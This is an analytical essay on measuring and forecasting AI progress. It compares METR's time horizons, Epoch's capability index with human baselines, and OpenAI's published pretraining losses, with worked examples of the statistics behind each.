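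Failed human attempts point in the opposite direction. METR leaves them out of its averages, so if one person finishes a task in four hours and another gives up after ten, it counts as a four-hour task. The second attempt suggests that the true figure is higher. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI horizons by 28–47%. METR says it excludes them because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Both positions are reasonable, and the right number probably lies between the results of excluding all failures and counting every one.

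The choice of average also affects human times. METR's lead author calculates that using the ordinary mean would raise them by about 25%. In the example of the two people above, the ordinary mean would be 2.5 hours instead of 2.

### Why the trend is more reliable than the horizons

Many of these errors change the horizons without changing how quickly they double. Suppose the best AI's horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If every human time in the suite were double its true value, the true rise would be from half an hour to four hours, which is still three doublings.

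ErnestScribbler tested the effect of uncertainty in human times by carrying it through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's lead author considers the long-run trend much more important than any model's exact horizon.

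The trend is more vulnerable to errors that affect only the long tasks. In the same example, if the one-hour figure is correct but the eight-hour figure should be four, there would be only two doublings in the year, or one every six months. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks lack measured times.

ErnestScribbler describes a related bias that can't be tested with METR's public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others. Progress would then have been faster than the chart suggests, so the error could be in either direction.

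### Does each doubling represent the same progress?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of the 26 systems, and used the data to estimate how that difficulty rises with human time.

Tasks get harder for AI fairly steadily as the time they take people increases, over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

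Equal steps in the logarithm of human time need not be equal steps in AI ability, which is the problem of interval scales again. Where success rates change little with task length, a small improvement can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon, so a forecaster who sees a sudden jump there should check how much the success rates changed.

The new curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' estimates moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. The change was smaller for stronger systems.

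Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the AI systems' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, the result looked almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. METR's line may therefore show progress in ability well even where the label in minutes is wrong. But this may not hold for longer tasks. Difficulty might level off again between tasks of, say, one week and one month, and the chart would then show a large jump after very little progress in ability.

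### Whether month-long tasks really exist

METR counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that this definition gets harder to apply as tasks get longer. An hour-long task like fixing one failed test is almost impossible to divide among people, because each step depends on what the previous one revealed. A simple browser game that takes a day to write is a little easier to divide, though whoever writes the rules keeps having to change the graphics. A month-long software project often benefits from being divided. Different people can build the checkout page and the inventory system,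 and a written plan helps even if one person does everything.

If large projects always divide neatly into 80-hour tasks, an AI that can reliably do such tasks could work on projects of any size. One copy would plan the work and assign the tasks, others would do them, and all would keep good records. The horizon would then stop being informative at around 80 hours, because a year-long project would require no additional abilities.

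Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from knowledge of it that nobody has written down. Splitting a six-month project so precisely that workers could do without this knowledge might take two months. But AI systems are cheap to run and can keep up tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do. Cotra therefore thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

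The argument also depends on the word "reliably". Suppose a project consists of ten 40-hour pieces and an AI has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. If the outcomes of its attempts were independent, it would complete all ten pieces at the first attempt in only about one in a thousand projects (0.5¹⁰). With a quick and accurate way to check each piece, it could retry the ones it failed, and would need 20 attempts on average to finish the project.

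But GPT-5's results suggest that retrying doesn't help in many cases. If each piece had a one-in-three chance of being one the AI always fails, the AI could finish only about 2% of ten-piece projects ((2/3)¹⁰), however often it tried. A person might be able to do the missing pieces, in which case the AI would still save a great deal of work.

One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team of people would need. A project that takes one person a year but a team two weeks would count as a two-week task. A proof that takes a mathematician a year would still count as a year-long task if extra colleagues wouldn't speed it up. This measure seems closer to what makes long work difficult, but timing teams is even more expensive than timing individuals, so it would probably have to rely almost entirely on estimates.

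### METR's November 2026 update

METR's earlier suite could no longer measure the best models well. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Other models, such as GPT-5.5, had no published horizon at that point. METR says it lacks the capacity to cover every release, so the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models.

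Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also adds more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment, on which models did worse than on coding. METR used a capability index called MCI alongside the time horizons.

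If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a rate between Time Horizon 1.1's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, they would grow about tenfold in a year. With a doubling time of seven months, they would grow a little more than threefold. At the faster rate, a factor-of-two error in a model's horizon would equal only 3.6 months of progress, so imprecise horizons would be less of a problem for a forecaster than an imprecise trend. The error would still matter to someone who wants to know what a particular model can do today.

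The longer tasks help distinguish between models that could complete nearly all of the old suite. They also make human working time a more hypothetical unit, because more of the scale now rests on estimates of how long people would take. If those estimates are all wrong by a similar factor, the trend will still hold. But METR will find it difficult to show that the error is consistent, since checking the estimates would mean paying people to do the tasks.

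### Do the horizons carry over to real work?

Many people take METR's chart as evidence about jobs. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart online are usually saying that AI models are improving so fast that they may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

METR rejects a direct inference from horizons to jobs, saying that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no program to score the result. In follow-up work, METR found that AI performance drops substantially when evaluators consider the quality of the whole result as well as the automatic score. METR's lead author also warns that AI companies can train their models on anything a program can grade, which makes it hard for METR to create such tasks without overestimating how well the models will do elsewhere.

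Human time doesn't always predict AI success. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. METR's lead author admits to still not knowing why. Nguyen and Fithian cite another study that found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the correlation is weak, researchers can still measure an AI's success rate, but knowing that it can do "two-hour tasks" doesn't help anyone predict which tasks it can do.

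Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of the METR chart greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. For the same models, the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

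These ratios are less reliable than they look, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a capability index; METR didn't measure them. An 80% horizon from real work is also extremely sensitive to requests that no system could fulfill. If a quarter of the requests were impossible or too vague to complete, the success rate could never exceed 75%, and the 80% horizon would be zero even if the AI completed every other request. METR makes the same point about faulty tasks in its own suite.

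Naam's broader conclusion still seems right, and METR's own statements support much of it. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and a factor of 33 or 41 falls well within that range. The gap doesn't refute METR's measurements of self-contained software tasks, but anyone forecasting AI's usefulness inside a company should start from that company's data if it exists. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart, which suggests that even the doubling time may not apply inside a company.

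A longer time horizon can also save less work than one might expect. METR's lead author expects that an AI with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but that each remaining failure would be more complicated and take a person longer to fix. To estimate the time saved, a forecaster would have to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results, checking them and doing the rest of the work themselves. The time horizon doesn't measure this because METR's tasks don't include any back-and-forth with a person, but a forecaster could get the information from screen recordings or detailed logs.

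## Putting models and tests on one capability scale

Researchers place a task on METR's scale by timing people doing it or estimating how long they would take. A capability index needs neither, because researchers infer each test's difficulty from how well AI models do on it. Two models can have values on the same index even if they have taken none of the same tests. Chess ratings similarly make it possible to compare players who have never played each other.

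### Chess ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives every player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. If Ana wins three games against Ben for every one she loses, her strength is three times his. If Ben wins two against Carl for every one he loses, Ana's strength is six times Carl's. She should therefore win six of every seven games against Carl, even if they have never played.

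Elo ratings put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. If players A and B have ratings *a* and *b*,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the ratings, so a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance at any level. In games with draws, the formula gives the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win.

Both systems assume strength has one dimension. If Ana usually beat Ben, Ben usually beat Carl, and Carl usually beat Ana, no set of ratings could fit the results.

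### Replacing the opponent with a test

A test question can replace one of the players, with a correct answer counted as a win for the model and a wrong answer as a loss. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods used for exams, uses this approach to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, applies the idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, use the formula

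expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, which equals the capability of a model that would score 50% on it.
- α is the benchmark's slope. If α is large, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.
- σ is the link function, the curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Epoch uses the logistic curve, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

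Solving for the gap gives *C* − *D* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / α, where *p* is the score. In an example from Lewis (2026, *General capability*), one model scores 88% on a test and another scores 27%. If α is 1, the first model is about 2.0 units above the test's difficulty, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.0, and the second is about 1.0 unit below it, since ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1.0. The models are therefore about three units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would put them about 1.5 units apart.

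### How overlapping tests tie the scale together

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one, but a third model has taken both. Suppose also that both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test's difficulty is set at zero.

| Model | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
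| New | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

The middle model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts its capability two units above that test's difficulty, at 2. It scores 27% on the hard test, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. The new model scores 73% on the hard test, which puts it one unit above that difficulty, so its capability is 4.

Neither test alone would have been much use for comparing the old and new models. The formula predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy test, where one more unit of capability would hardly change its score, and that the old model would score about 5% on the hard test.

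Saturated tests are still useful because they can separate older models and link them to newer ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists several old benchmarks that the index keeps, including GSM8K (school math problems) and WinoGrande (common sense). Without them, the index couldn't go back as far.

With real data, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models provide few links.

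The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores barely distinguish a very hard test from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

The scores also leave the zero point and the size of a unit undetermined. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable.

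### The forecast to October 2028

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best available models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5. The formula doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the trend to be a straight line.

Extending the line for three years gave a forecast of about 4.4 units by October 2028. To make this easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons and found that

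time horizon in minutes ≈ exp(3.69*C* − 4.58).

The fit had an *R*² of 0.85, so capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median *R*² for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR's estimate at the time was 2.3 hours.

The paper converts its 2028 forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4 and 2,800 for 4.5, which would be 48 to 70 working weeks of 40 hours. A difference of 0.1 units changes the predicted horizon by about 45%, so the forecast is much less precise in hours than it looks in capability units.

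Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low a year later, probably because reasoning models arrived. When they allowed the trend line to change slope once, the change came in April 2024, and the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units.

In simulations where progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulations that had none. A forecaster who sees a bend in the index should therefore look for other evidence before relying on it.

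### Where the index stands now

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on its release in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Progress so far has been somewhat faster than the paper's forecast of 0.55 units a year. In the paper, GPT-5 was 0.68 or 0.84 units ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the version of the older model. The same gap is 20 points on the public index, so the forecast is equivalent to roughly 13 to 16 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 came out 15 months after GPT-5 and scored 24 points higher, a rate of about 19 points a year. But the conversion is rough, and the rate depends on only two models. Bogaart and colleagues also note that Claude Fable 5.2 is a single data point above the recent trend.

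Small gaps between models' scores are uncertain. Epoch recently adopted a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each model and the probability that one model is more capable than another. Barry presents this in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. Under the new method, GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

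A model's score can change after its release, because Epoch fits all the results together. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 points, three fewer than it had in November. A forecast with a threshold of, say, 180 should therefore specify the date on which the judge will read the index.

Lee also shows that a single score can hide differences between a model's skills. Astra scored 170 on Epoch's separate math index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Ho and colleagues found similar differences in 2025. Their formula predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but recent Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch's Greg Burnham analyzed much the same data and found a second dimension, strong coding combined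 with weak vision and math, which he named "Claudiness". The software index is therefore probably a better starting point than a single overall score for forecasting progress in programming.

### METR's index and time horizons

Kinniment and colleagues describe the statistical method behind MCI, METR's own index, in a separate appendix to the November 2026 update.

An index and a time horizon differ mainly in how they define a task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's time horizon as a form of item response theory in which human working time stands in for difficulty. If *C* is the logarithm of the AI's horizon and *D* is the logarithm of the time a person needs, METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's. An index doesn't tie difficulty to human time, so a ten-minute task can turn out to be harder for AI than a half-hour one.

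An index can combine many tests that nobody has timed people on. This is particularly attractive for very long tasks, where METR relies heavily on estimates of human time. However, an index's values are harder to interpret, because most readers can make sense of "a horizon of five hours" but not "155 points".

A forecaster can sometimes convert between capability index scores and time horizons. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on its Capabilities Index (ECI) roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch launched the index. This conversion is specific to ECI and may not hold for horizons far longer than those of the models at the time.

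### Placing people on Epoch's scale

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds people to the index to make it easier to interpret. The method treats each group of people like another AI model, using published human scores on the same benchmarks. Each crossing date in this table marks when a straight line through the best models' capabilities reaches the human level.

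| Group | Estimated capability | Date AI crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people, mostly online workers | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists, educated in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | Not given |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 |

These levels depend on which tests are counted. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. With those benchmarks included, average people ranked above the experts. Online workers had mostly taken common-sense tests, which the formula rates as difficult because AI models used to fail them, while the experts had taken difficult science exams.

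Most groups also have only two to four scores. The level for top performers is based on two scores of 90%, one by a top GeoBench player and one by a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist on a set of competition problems. The interval around the October 2027 date runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it doesn't include the uncertainty about the human level itself, which is probably much larger.

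The line used to calculate the crossing dates rises by about 0.8 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the original paper. Both slopes could still reflect the same rate of progress, because removing tests and choosing a new test to define zero can change the size of a unit. Forecasters therefore shouldn't compare values from the two scales directly.

One reader objected that average people and experts are still employable, so AI can't have passed them in any general sense. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that the levels describe accuracy on closed technical questions and don't show that a model can replace anyone at work. With that restriction, the human levels help a reader picture what a score means. They add little to the forecast, since the trend comes from the AI models. They also bring back all the problems of human baselines.

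### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that no current measure of AI capability, including this index, is an interval scale. If so, these measures can't be used to show that progress is speeding up.

Lewis separates two inferences that people often make together. The first is from a measurement to the thing it measures, such as skill at answering math questions. The second is from that skill to what people care about, such as ability in mathematics. Both links have to be extremely tight before equal differences in the measurement can represent equal differences in ability. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on an exam and another gets 4, the first is probably better at math, but the scores don't show that the student is 50% better.

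The same objection applies to every yardstick:

| Yardstick | What a step on it measures | Why equal steps may not be equal gains in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Extra tasks completed | The designer chose how many easy and hard tasks to include |
| Elo rating | Better odds of winning | A slight advantage can be enough to win nearly every game |
| Capability index | Higher expected scores on many tests | The link function fixes the spacing, and the tests change over time |
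| Prediction error | Better guesses about text | Better guesses may not make a model more useful in proportion |
| Time horizon | Longer tasks, in human time | The time people need may grow exponentially with difficulty |

Lewis illustrates Elo ratings with two people, Alice and Bob, who apply for the same jobs. Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. If Alice and Bob were rated on winning jobs, the gap between their ratings would be large in the first case and tiny in the second, although neither had become any better at the work.

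### The link function fixes the spacing

In Epoch's formula, how much capability a model gains when its test score rises depends on the shape of the curve relating scores to capability. With the logistic curve and a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a test is a gain of 1.0 unit, and going from 88% to 98% is a gain of 1.9 units. If scores instead rose linearly with capability up to 100%, the second gain would be less than half the first (10 percentage points against 23).

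We can't determine from the benchmark data which curve is right. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried the straight-line version and found that it fit about as well, with an *R*² of 0.868 versus 0.864 for the logistic curve. But Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, because another reasonable curve would change the gaps between particular models much more than the general trend.

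Assuming less about the curve doesn't solve the problem. If each benchmark can have a rising curve of any shape, researchers can learn only the order of the models from the data. They can get a true interval scale by picking benchmarks that all have the same slope, but its unit is the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Lewis considers this a good scale but thinks it measures the wrong thing.

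### Tests built to suit current models

Lewis's more serious concern is that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and so did many new tests of math, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the mix of tests moved toward what the new models were good at, their scores on the index would rise faster even if their general ability didn't improve any faster.

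Some of the evidence fits this. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or twice as steep without a correction Epoch applies. Epoch's formula is supposed to allow for different slopes, but it can do so only by assuming every benchmark has the same basic curve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of math tests. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The agreement between the measures is less convincing if they share a fault, and Lewis thinks METR's suite may have a similar one. Its shortest tasks are single steps, while most of the longer ones require many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a 20-step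 task rises from 12% to 36% (0.9²⁰ and 0.95²⁰). Progress would therefore seem to speed up when models moved from short tasks to long ones, which happened at around the same time.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and Lewis and Epoch AI each offer a plausible explanation. Lewis attributes this to WeirdML being a single benchmark, so its mix of tasks didn't change. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for its unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and adds that there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

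The accelerations also don't match exactly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. Lewis admits that the case for an artifact is far from conclusive, since the newer tests might have steeper slopes that the formula handles correctly. It seems likely that progress on math and programming really did speed up in 2024, but the size of the speedup is very uncertain.

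### How a straight line and an exponential can agree

Epoch's index shows roughly steady progress while METR's time horizons rise exponentially, but both can describe the same improvement. For example, if every five points on the index go with one doubling of the horizon, a model that goes from 150 to 155, 160 and 165 might have horizons of 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours. One of Lewis's readers made a similar point about the Bradley–Terry model, in which steady gains in rating are the same thing as exponential gains in strength.

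Both descriptions lead to odd conclusions if taken literally. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, the gain of 426 minutes between them was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was only 1.3 doublings, which seems much more sensible.

Lewis suggests that AI time horizons may grow exponentially partly because human working time tends to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for the person doing it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outsiders on tasks from METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as good at programming. If working time rises this way with difficulty in general, steady progress in AI ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons.

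This doesn't prove that the straight line is correct. An early version of Epoch's index showed a jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users had been more impressed by the earlier jump. Ho and colleagues suggested that the data on the older models might be too sparse. Another possibility is that the index doesn't measure what impresses people.

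### What a forecaster can still use

A scale can predict a specific outcome well without measuring "true capability". One of Lewis's readers compared the problem to engineering, where people choose an outcome they need, find measurements that might predict it, and keep checking whether they do. Lewis accepts that measures can be tested against reality this way, and hopes AI researchers might eventually find a better scale, as physicists did for temperature after years of using imperfect thermometers.

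A capability index can be used for forecasting because its values can be converted back into test scores. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index value of 142 scored 78% on a set of competition math problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. A forecaster can extend the index to a future date, convert the projected value into an expected score on a particular test, and later compare that with the actual score. An accurate forecast is useful whether or not equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability.

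Epoch AI tested which trend forecasts best by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and comparing how well they predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the three measures that accelerated. Even if part of the 2024 bend came from the choice of tests, the steeper recent line is probably the better choice for forecasting the index itself. But the usefulness of AI at work may not have accelerated by the same amount.

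Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad choice for questions about AI in general. The amount customers pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. But economic measures often lag behind what AI can do, and revenue can grow quickly while effects on employment remain hard to see.

Replacing Epoch's scores with ranks changes little, as the two have a correlation of about 0.97. A forecaster who trusts only the order of the models can still tell which model leads, when another model first passes it, and how many months one group of developers is behind another. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scores about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models did six to seven months earlier. Rescaling the scores without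 changing their order would not change that lag, because it is measured in months.

But ranks can't show whether progress is speeding up. If a company releases one large upgrade after six months, the top rank rises once, whereas releasing the same improvement in 100 small steps would raise it 100 times. The order of models can also change with the mix of tests, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so anyone forecasting that one model will outrank another still has to name the index.

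## Using prediction error as the measure of progress

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting a fixed body of text, so unlike a capability index, it does not depend on which tests people write or which ones they run on the model. A developer can calculate it the same way for a model from 2022 and a model from 2026, and can do so before post-training begins.

### How probabilities become a loss

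A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. An evaluator looks up the probability the model gave to the token that really does come next, takes the natural logarithm and reverses its sign. The loss is the average of these numbers over *n* tokens:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose the text is "For breakfast she ate two eggs" and the model has to predict the last three words, each of which is one token. The probabilities are invented.

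| Actual next token | Probability from the model | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| ate | 50% | 0.69 |
| two | 25% | 1.39 |
| eggs | 80% | 0.22 |

The three numbers add up to 2.30, so the loss is about 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Because the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, people also call it log-perplexity.

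Confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. If the model had given "eggs" a probability of only 1%, that token would have contributed 4.6, and the loss would have been 2.2.

Prediction is closely related to compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store each token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so better predictions let it store a text in less space. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

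Loss needs no human baseline because the text itself contains every right answer, so nobody has to time people or judge finished work. But the model must not have seen the text in training, or it could have a low loss from memorization. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes, quotes OpenAI staff who joke that a model *is* its loss on the company's internal code, which they consider their best test text because it isn't public.

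### Scaling laws

When developers train larger models on more text, loss usually falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. A simple version is

loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^α,

where *C* is the amount of computing used in training and *E* is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because some of any text is unpredictable. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and α from smaller training runs, then use the curve to predict the loss of a large model before they pay for it.

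In a hypothetical example, *E* is 0.50 and every tenfold increase in computing removes 20% of the loss above *E*. A loss that starts at 0.90 would fall to 0.820, then 0.756, then 0.705. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.08 and the third by only 0.05, although the third adds a hundred times as much computing as the first.

A scaling law applies to only one way of training. Better data or a better training method can lower the whole curve, so a forecaster who knows only how much compute a company will have may predict the loss badly.

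### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Companies have usually kept their models' losses secret. Pachocki published OpenAI's in November 2026 to support a proposal that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. The figures come from a fixed set of OpenAI's code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main figures with the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The middle column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities a model with that loss assigns to the correct tokens.

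| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, not specified |

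The probability per token rose from 37% to 47% between the first ChatGPT and models that produce new mathematics. This difference compounds over a text because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. Over 100 tokens, or a few lines of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text a probability about ten billion (e²³) times as high as a model with a loss of 0.99 does.

According to Pachocki, solutions to long-open problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and suspects that nobody may be testing for it today. This could well be right, but nobody can score it as a forecast of abilities because it includes a level of loss but no specific ability.

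For most of the period covered, loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, gives losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

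### How much the 2026 bend changes a date

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A forecaster who wants to know when loss will reach Pachocki's range gets very different answers from the two rates:

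| Change in loss | At 0.156 a year | At 0.022 a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.76 to 0.70 | 4.6 months | 2.7 years |
| From 0.76 to 0.68 | 6.2 months | 3.6 years |
| From 0.732 to 0.70 | 2.5 months | 1.5 years |

Counting from November 2026, a released model would reach 0.70 around April 2027 at the new rate and in summer 2029 at the old one. The unreleased model is already about halfway there, so the forecast also has to specify whether unreleased models count.

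Uncertainty about the size of the acceleration matters much less. 机器之心 reports that METR put it at roughly four to ten times the old rate. If the old rate was 0.022 a year, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about eight months at four times that rate and a little over three months at ten times.

The bend itself is less certain, because the steep line covers only about nine months. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

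One possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the published figures may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the loss per token rises, even if the model predicts the code just as well. If it needs 3% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.94 with the new tokenizer, and progress before 2026 would have been faster than the chart suggests. An error of this size would make the bend less sharp but couldn't account for most of it.

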